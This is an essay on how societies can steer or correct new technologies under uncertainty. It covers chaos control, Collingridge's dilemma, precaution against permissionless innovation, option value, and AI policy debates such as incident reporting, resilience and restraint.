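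### Hourly corrections to a simulated cyclone

Meteorologists have returned to von Neumann's idea with these methods. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried to stop the fluid in Lorenz's three equations from reversing direction, using a controller that had only imperfect measurements of the system's state. According to Physics World's *weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, they kept the fluid rolling the same way at least 80% of the time, provided the controller predicted far enough ahead.

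Sawada and colleagues tried a related method on a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller combined new measurements with an ensemble of 100 forecasts, ran the ensemble one hour ahead and calculated where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm most. They ran six versions, ranging from changing the air over a wide area to changing it in very few places, and the storm weakened in all but the last.

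Because the controller kept changing where it intervened, it could work on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean had found that about 100,000 would be needed. The intervention would still have to cut evaporation in the targeted places by 25–50%, and ships or aircraft would have to keep moving to new positions. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that this is feasible. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) notes that no study had controlled severe weather in the real world. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would redirect extreme weather with small, well-timed pushes, but acknowledges that calculating the best push in a full model of the atmosphere is not practical.

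Nobody has carried out von Neumann's plan, but chaos alone does not rule it out. The main obstacles now seem to be energy, equipment and computing power.

### What a society would need

The cyclone's controller managed with forecasts one hour long because it could act every hour. In general, a controller only has to forecast as far ahead as its own delay, the time $\tau$ between a measurement and the moment when the correction based on it takes effect. The formula for the forecast horizon gives the longest delay it can afford, with the largest tolerable deviation $D$ in place of natural variation:

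$$\tau < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{\delta_0}$$

If the measurement error $\delta_0$ is 1% of the tolerable deviation and its growth rate $\lambda$ makes it double every two days, it reaches the tolerable deviation in about 13 days. Someone who can act within a day can therefore, in principle, keep control indefinitely, while someone who needs three weeks cannot.

Besides fast measurement, the method of Ott and colleagues requires knowing what a small change will do next and being able to make that change. City traffic lights meet all three requirements. Gershenson (2011) estimates in *Facing Complexity* that nobody can predict a car's position much more than two minutes ahead. He therefore designed lights that respond to the traffic in front of them and favor streets with more demand. Cars on quieter streets wait slightly longer, gather into groups and then cross together. He reports that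 this reduced waiting times by more than half.

A central bank is in a weaker position to steer by correction. It gets monthly inflation figures and can change interest rates whenever it likes, but a change may take a year or more to have its full effect. Economists also disagree about how large that effect will be, and, as Lucas argued, people may respond differently once they get used to the policy.

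Someone trying to steer the social consequences of a new technology usually has even less to work with. Nobody was measuring courtship when the first cars were sold, and nobody can know how people will respond to a rule about a new machine until somebody tries one. Control is also divided among many parties, including manufacturers, legislators, courts and users. Kevin Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that society has "no outside platform" from which anyone could steer it and no control dial inside it, and that people can at best prod and coordinate it from within. This is a little too strong, since speed limits and fuel taxes have changed how people drive. But members of a society disagree about where to go, a difficulty Ott and colleagues didn't face because they could choose which cycle they wanted.

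Researchers also don't know whether societies are chaotic. If they aren't, small interventions will have small effects, and a government that wants to change the consequences of a technology will need large and expensive interventions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A way of controlling a technology that works while it is new may stop working later. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, made this the central problem of his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

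Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) describes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on air quality, oil supplies or social life. By 1980 the effects were well known, but change was difficult. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies adapt to a successful one until changing it means changing them as well. Anyone who wanted fewer cars in 1980 had to deal with the suburbs, supermarkets and oil refineries that depended on them.

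*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people build it, use it on a large scale and fit it into their economic and social lives. That same process entrenches the technology, so waiting for better evidence usually makes it harder to change.

A correct forecast is sometimes not enough to make a government act. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson was warning publicly that it would slowly poison people in cities. He could not prove his case at the time, and the companies selling the fuel insisted that it was safe. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

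### Technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be discovered and corrected quickly and cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting could solve the dilemma. This is a more modest standard than von Neumann's "small, correct decisions", since the decisions only have to be correctable.

Genus and Stirling collect Collingridge's practical suggestions in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They find that researchers often cite his dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform well when people make mistakes, and managing entrenchment. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones. For example, a country that orders one large power station may not find out for ten years whether it needed all that capacity.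 If it instead adds a tenth of the capacity each year, and demand stops growing after three years, it can stop building with seven tenths of the money unspent.

Cities that followed this advice might have kept their trams running as car ownership grew. They would not have needed to foresee traffic jams, and when the jams came, people would still have had another way to get to work.

Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much of it to pay for. Half-empty trams are expensive, but in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or the cost of the pollution itself. Some mistakes are also too small or rare to be worth preparing for, and for urgent problems such as finding a cure for AIDS, a fast but inflexible approach may be better.

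The objection is a good one, but the necessary estimate can be quite rough. Let $c$ be the extra cost of a design that is easy to correct, $q$ the chance of a serious mistake, $L$ the cost of putting the mistake right with the ordinary design and $E$ the cost with the flexible one. The flexible design is worth buying on average if

$$c < q(L - E)$$

If an easily corrected option costs 5 more but reduces the cost of repairing a serious mistake from 100 to 20, it is worth choosing when the chance of such a mistake is more than about 6%. A planner only needs to judge whether mistakes of that size are reasonably common, not predict what the mistake will be, and experience with similar technologies can help with that judgment. Genus and Stirling note that people may avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions. Croy concludes that developers should include some easily corrected options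 among those they pursue, and that choosing well among them takes at least some ability to predict.

### Popper's piecemeal reform

Collingridge's approach owed a lot to Popper, who had recommended something similar for politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted plans to redesign a whole society with what he called piecemeal social engineering. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what he expected, and is ready to reverse the change.

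Popper favored small reforms mainly because people learn more from them. If a government changes ten things at once and unemployment rises, any of the ten could be the cause. Popper also thought that leaders with a grand plan tend to stop listening to complaints, because any great change upsets many people and the leaders come to expect it. They then ignore evidence of their mistakes.

Some changes don't work in small steps, however. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night in 1967, because having some drivers on each side would have been worse than either rule. Technologies that become more useful as more people use them pose a similar problem. A town that tests a new payment system in three shops may conclude that nobody wants it, even if everyone would use it once every shop accepted it. Piecemeal reform is therefore better at improving an existing arrangement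 than at moving to a very different one.

### The record of technology assessment offices

Some legislatures have tried to address the other side of Collingridge's dilemma by learning more about technologies early. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995 to save money. Several European countries, including France, Britain and Germany, created their own offices, which have lasted longer.

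It is hard to say how well such offices have worked. Many of their reports set out policy options rather than forecasts that anyone could score, and nobody seems to have checked the predictions they did make as thoroughly as Albright checked Kahn and Wiener's. The results also depend on value judgements, such as which costs to include and how to put a price on things like privacy.

A report written before a technology spreads is a forecast, with the usual problems of forecasts. Researchers in the Netherlands developed an alternative called constructive technology assessment, in which engineers hear about likely social problems while they are still designing the technology. This is closer to correction, because the assessors can learn from each version and influence the next one. It works only if the engineers' employers are willing to change the product.

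### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments now face Collingridge's problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers often have to weigh possible risks before there is much scientific evidence about them. Measures taken early may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if a new ability arrives suddenly. Collingridge worried mainly that waiting makes change expensive, while the report puts more emphasis on the risk of having too little time to respond at all.

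Governments can get evidence sooner by making companies report what goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws also make developers publish safety frameworks, so officials can compare a company's plans with what happened.

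Incident reports can help airlines learn from one another's near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same ridge after misunderstanding the same instructions, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system to share such warnings among airlines. NASA has run it since 1976.

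The AI laws cover a narrower set of events. Under the California law, for example, critical incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Such a report could reveal a dangerous fault but not a gradual change in how people live. If pupils slowly learned less because AI did their homework, no company would have an incident to report, and schools would have to discover the problem from test results. A report also changes nothing unless somebody understands it and has the power to act on it.

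Correction can also be too slow. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. If the time horizons of AI systems double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they grow about tenfold in a year. Time horizons do not measure danger, but legislators who take a year to make each correction will often be responding to outdated systems. Reporting within 72 hours shortens only the first part of that delay.

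### Harm that comes too fast, stays hidden or can't be undone

Correction fails if the harm is complete before anyone can respond. In 1955 von Neumann warned that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons might decide a war before anyone could develop countermeasures. The sequence of small decisions he proposed would be little use in such a war, which may be why he thought the better solution was to end war itself.

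Harm can also stay hidden until a technology is in wide use. Companies began selling refrigerators that used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930. The chemicals seemed exceptionally safe because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. More than 40 years later, in 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. The correction worked, partly because the chemicals came from a few companies that could develop substitutes. But scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

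Trial and error fails when the harm is permanent, because a society can't undo the harm once it notices it. Suppose each of a hundred new technologies independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe from which a society cannot recover. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Collingridge could reply that his rule already covers such cases, since an irreversible mistake is not easy to correct. But to apply the rule, people would still have to forecast which technologies could do irreversible harm, although this forecast would be much less detailed than a prediction of everything a technology will do.

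Developers can sometimes gain time by releasing a technology in stages, as drug companies do when they test a medicine on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. This limits the damage from problems that appear in a small group, but it does not reveal those that appear only when millions of people use the technology. A trial with ten cars in 1908 could have shown that brakes fail and horses panic, but not that widespread car use causes traffic jams.

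## How much caution ignorance justifies

People have to decide whether to permit a technology before they know how it will affect society. Writers who agree on this have drawn opposite conclusions. Some want governments to leave inventors alone until somebody shows that an invention is harmful, while others want inventors to show that it is safe before using it.

### Hayek's gardener

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek warned governments against acting on knowledge they don't have. His main example was unemployment, which economists had for thirty years advised governments they could prevent by keeping total spending high enough. The evidence looked scientific because total spending and total employment are both measurable. Hayek thought unemployment arose instead when wages and prices in different industries moved away from the levels that would match workers to jobs. Nobody could calculate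 those levels, because they depend on facts scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He cited with approval sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who held that only God could know the mathematical price of a thing.

Hayek concluded that planners should work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape what they make. For a new technology, this might mean enforcing contracts, making companies pay for the damage they cause, and otherwise letting firms and customers experiment. Firms would then lose their own money when they guessed wrong, instead of everybody being affected by a planner's mistake. Hayek also feared that officials who overrated their knowledge would gain new powers to coerce people.

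Hayek's argument is strongest when somebody has the relevant knowledge and a reason to act on it. Before 1974 nobody knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, so the price of a refrigerator could not reflect the danger. Even afterwards, a single buyer had little reason to pay extra to protect an ozone layer that everybody shares. Hayek's lecture also gives little help with recognising harmful technologies early.

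### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer offers regulators a more definite rule. He accepts that nobody can accurately predict how people will use new tools or which tools will succeed. He concludes that governments should allow new technologies unless those who want a restriction make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) lists related principles, such as treating an innovation as innocent until proven guilty and preferring to remedy harms after they occur rather than impose controls in advance.

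Thierer's best example is the internet. American authorities prohibited its commercial use until 1989. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was antisocial and illegal. Thierer assumes that the officials meant well but could not imagine online shops or search engines. Nobody complained about lacking them, because nobody knew what they were missing. This is why he thinks regulators underestimate the harm that restrictions do. A patient injured by a drug can sue, but people rarely know that they would have benefited from an invention that never appeared.

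The internet is a favourable case for Thierer's rule, though. Under that rule, companies could have gone on selling leaded petrol after 1925, because its critics could not yet prove it was harmful. If evidence of a harm takes decades to appear, a government that waits for proof will let people suffer the harm in the meantime.

### Jonas and the precautionary principle

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He noted that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who shared a time and place, so a good person could follow them without knowing much about the future. The effects of modern technology add up over generations, may be irreversible, and fall partly on people not yet born, who cannot vote. Jonas thought this gave people a duty to learn the consequences of their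 actions. But their power to act had outgrown their power to predict, and he argued that this ignorance was "itself a reason for responsible restraint".

In a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas turned this into a rule that forecasts of doom should take priority over forecasts of bliss. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that the rule depends on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. The rule is fairly persuasive when limited to such gambles. A company may risk its own money for a large profit, but it's hard to see what profit would entitle it to risk everyone else's future. It is much less persuasive for ordinary risks, such as those of a new kind of bicycle.

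Jonas also answered people who mock failed prophecies of doom. In a passage that Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes, he wrote that people make such prophecies to stop them from coming true. The 1974 warning about CFCs fits this description, since governments acted on it. But no disaster would follow a mistaken warning either, so anyone defending a failed prophecy has to show that people changed course because of it.

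Jonas often gets credit for the theory behind the precautionary principle, although German environmental policy used an early version in the mid-1970s, before his book appeared. Governments adopted a weak form of the principle in the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, agreeing that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, takes a stronger form and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

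Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, but he objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If a regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until its makers prove it safe, some patients may die without it, so the principle rules out the delay as well as the medicine. Sunstein thinks people miss this partly because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and partly because they wrongly assume that nature is harmless.

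Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form makes it clear to companies that they must research the dangers of their products. This is an advantage over waiting for proof of harm, which can make it profitable for a company not to look for dangers. But the standard of proof still has to be one that somebody could meet. In 1908 no carmaker could have proved that cars would do no serious harm over the next seventy years, so requiring such proof would have amounted to a ban.

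A burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, as it usually is for new technologies. Thierer and the environmentalists at Wingspread could therefore agree about everything that is unknown and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. Let $q$ be the chance that a technology is seriously harmful, $H$ the cost of allowing it if it is, and $G$ the benefit lost by blocking it if it isn't. Allowing it is better on average if

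$$q < \frac{G}{G + H}$$

If blocking a harmless technology is as bad as allowing a harmful one, a government should allow any technology that is more likely than not to be harmless. If allowing a harmful one is 19 times as bad, the government should block any technology with more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Presuming a technology harmless until it is proven harmful likewise makes sense if wrongly blocking it is the worse mistake, which is probably true of a new video game but not of a new virus.

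### Jasanoff's questions

An average can also hide who suffers from a mistake. Suppose a new factory makes each of nine people better off by 2 and the tenth, who lives next to it, worse off by 10. The total gain is 8, but the tenth might reasonably object.

In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how governments use science, proposes adding four questions to the usual forecasts of risk: what a technology is for, who will be hurt, who will benefit, and how anyone can know. She contrasts these questions with "technologies of hubris", her name for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis. She thinks experts who use these methods concentrate on what they can measure and become overconfident about the rest. For example, toxicologists had developed very refined tests of single chemicals, but people are usually exposed to many at once.

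Experts may keep such assumptions even after a disaster. In 1984 an American-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a gas that killed thousands of people. The chemical industry then improved its internal accounting and how it communicated risks. But according to Jasanoff, nobody developed a method for assessing what can go wrong when a company moves a technology to a country with a very different industrial culture.

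Her questions are useful because people can answer some of them without a detailed forecast. A planner in 1908 could not have predicted the traffic jam, but could have worked out that people beside busy roads would breathe the exhaust and that children could no longer play there. The planner could also have asked those people what they thought. Jasanoff doesn't believe public meetings are enough, because people may lack the time or knowledge to take part, or hear of a plan too late to change it, and more openness can make a dispute worse. She expects discussion of her four questions to go better, but gives little evidence that it does. The questions also don't settle what to do when the people who would benefit and the people who would be hurt still disagree.

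### When waiting pays

In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the animals that tried to eat them. In 1926 Australians had released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. Neither release could have been undone, but the moth cleared most of the cactus within about a decade.

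In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision involves a loss that is easy to overlook, because whoever makes it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

Suppose a government is thinking of releasing an insect that eats a troublesome weed. There is an 80% chance that the insect will do only good, worth 100, and a 20% chance that it will become a pest and cost 200. Releasing it now is worth

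$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 40$$

on average. This is better than never releasing it, which is worth 0. But the government could first run a five-year trial in closed greenhouses. If the trial showed for certain how the insect would behave, the government would release it only if it was harmless. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit by 10, because the weed does damage in the meantime. Waiting is then worth $0.8 \times 90 = 72$, so the option to decide later is worth 32 more than an immediate release.

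The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | Release now | Wait five years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release is irreversible, and delay costs 10 | 40 | 72 | Wait |
| Release is irreversible, and delay costs 60 | 40 | 32 | Release now |
| Officials can remove the insect, which limits the loss to 20, and delay costs 10 | 76 | 72 | Release now |
| Release is irreversible, delay costs 10, and the trial reveals nothing | 40 | 32 | Release now |

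In general, let $p$ be the chance that the insect is harmless, $c$ the benefit lost by delay, $L$ the loss if the insect becomes a pest, and $s$ the share of harmful insects that the trial would detect. If the trial raises no false alarms, waiting is better when

$$pc < (1-p)\,s\,L$$

With a delay cost of 10, the trial is worth running as long as it detects more than a fifth of harmful insects. The government does not need an exact value for $p$, the chance of harm, either. If the trial is perfect, waiting is better whenever $p$ is above about 5%, or above 23% if the delay cost is 60.

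Medicine has examples for and against caution. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence. The drug was already on sale in other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Her caution spared most American families that harm. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the same agency's headquarters to demand faster approval of new drugs. For patients who expected to die within a year or two, the harm from a delay was as irreversible as the harm from a bad drug.

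The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants to delay a technology because of its social consequences. Researchers can test what an insect eats in a greenhouse, but people often learn what a technology does to a society only by using it widely. Michael Crow, a university president, argues in *None Dare Call It Hubris*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the only way to reduce uncertainty about the future is to act and carefully observe the results. He therefore wants flexible institutions and rejects the precautionary principle as paralysing, but his advice is good only when people can undo what they have tried.

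### Speeding up protective technologies

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from danger, which he called differential technological development. A virus made in a laboratory, for example, will do less harm if a vaccine for it already exists. In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea further, using the example of governments that made it easier to give up coal by subsidising solar panels and wind turbines.

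Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a version called d/acc, for defensive acceleration, which would focus on technologies that favour defence over attack. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes it as a way to avoid a future in which a few organisations develop powerful AI in secret.

The obvious objection is that someone has to know in advance which technologies are protective, and the policy was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile shields, which look purely defensive, partly out of fear that a country with a good one might dare to strike first. Von Neumann had rejected bans on dangerous technologies for a similar reason.

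The policy requires some foresight, but it can work even if officials make some mistakes. Suppose that speeding up a protective technology does 1 unit of good, and that speeding up a dangerous one by mistake does 3 units of harm. The policy then does more good than harm on average if officials classify more than three quarters of technologies correctly. This may be realistic for better ventilation in schools or vaccines for known diseases, whose effects people already understand fairly well. It is much harder for a general-purpose technology at an early stage, when no one has yet thought of many of its later uses.

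### Resilience or restraint for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new tools. They think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on the estimate. So they prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences where attackers are likely to strike. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is planning an advertisement or a fraud, so an email filter may be a better place to stop fraud than the AI model. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies'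 security.

AI has increased coding far more than software releases, which supports the view that useful effects lag behind abilities. Harmful effects need not lag as much. A bank may take years to rebuild its business around AI, but a criminal needs only one working method and no one's approval. Resilience helps only with disasters that leave people able to recover.

People who worry about a permanent catastrophe therefore argue for restraint, also without a precise forecast. According to an article in Lawfare, many scholars of regulation think precaution may be right when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Policymakers can then use the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

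Maximin ignores probabilities, so it can lead to absurd choices when people know the probabilities. In the insect example, if delay subtracts 60, following the rule means waiting even when the chance of harm is only 1%, although an immediate release would then be worth 97 and waiting about 40. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, proposed limiting the rule to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable worst outcomes under the other options.

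For advanced AI, the second of these is probably the hardest to meet. A healthy person might give up a few years of faster progress without much regret, but someone with an incurable disease might not. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns that a policy that removes the worst case may also remove "miracles". Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. A paper from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, therefore recommends comparing the worst case of releasing an AI application with the worst case of withholding it.

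Another argument for restraint treats human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock, who write about AI law, accept the logic but doubt that it settles the matter. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have ended humanity, so its benefits could be infinite too, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer. They add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it.

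Winter and Bullock's own proposal is close to buying an option. Governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but would spend almost any amount on experts, testing and legal powers so that they could regulate quickly and competently if they had to. Winter and Bullock say that building this capacity takes years, and that a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. In the insect example, this would mean paying for a more informative trial while the release went ahead. The approach is sensible if most mistakes can be corrected, or if clear evidence comes before the irreversible ones, but it offers little protection if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe.

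### Whether ignorance is symmetrical

All the arguments for caution face the difficulty that if nobody can foresee a technology's harms, nobody can foresee its benefits either. Ignorance alone therefore seems to favour neither allowing a technology nor banning it. Bans also have unforeseen consequences. Winter and Bullock think that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned more fossil fuel and people breathed the pollution.

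The objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "nobody knows" to either "stop" or "go ahead". The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, whose book *Power Without Knowledge* Kevin Corcoran discusses for Econlib, argued that officials who admit a policy will have side effects they cannot name are not entitled to claim that its benefits exceed its costs. The same applies to an inventor who admits this about a machine.

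Good and bad effects can differ in importance even when people know equally little about both. Suppose a technology will be worth either 60 or −40, with equal chances, for an average of 10. If people become more uncertain, so that the outcomes are 160 and −140, the average is still 10. But if a society can't recover from a loss above 100, the second gamble could destroy everything it might have achieved later, and a gain of 160 wouldn't make up for that. More uncertainty is therefore a reason for more caution only when it includes a chance of ruin.

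Delaying a technology can also ruin a society if the technology would have prevented some other catastrophe, so the risk of delay has to be weighed against the risk of release. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe if its makers release it now, and a 4% chance if they first spend ten years on safety research. Other dangers, such as pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, and the technology would halve that chance. Ten years of delay then adds about half a percentage point of risk from other dangers and removes one percentage point of risk from the technology, so it makes society safer. If the research would reduce the 5% only to 4.8%, the delay makes society less safe. In both cases, some people whom the technology could have saved will die during those ten years.

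Winter and Bullock prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is a reasonable guide to ordinary harms, but a weaker one to permanent catastrophes. A record of a hundred comparable technologies without such a catastrophe would not rule out a 3% risk from each, since the chance of that record would still be about 5% ($0.97^{100}$). The record might also be incomplete, because a society that had suffered such a catastrophe might have nobody left to record it.

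Ignorance justifies more caution about some technologies than others. In 1908 nobody had a good reason to think that cars could do permanent harm to a whole society, and delaying them for a few years would have taught people little about traffic jams. There was a case for keeping the trams running and monitoring air pollution, but not for banning cars. An engineered insect that spreads by itself calls for more caution than a car, even if its likely effects are milder, because nobody can withdraw it once it has spread.
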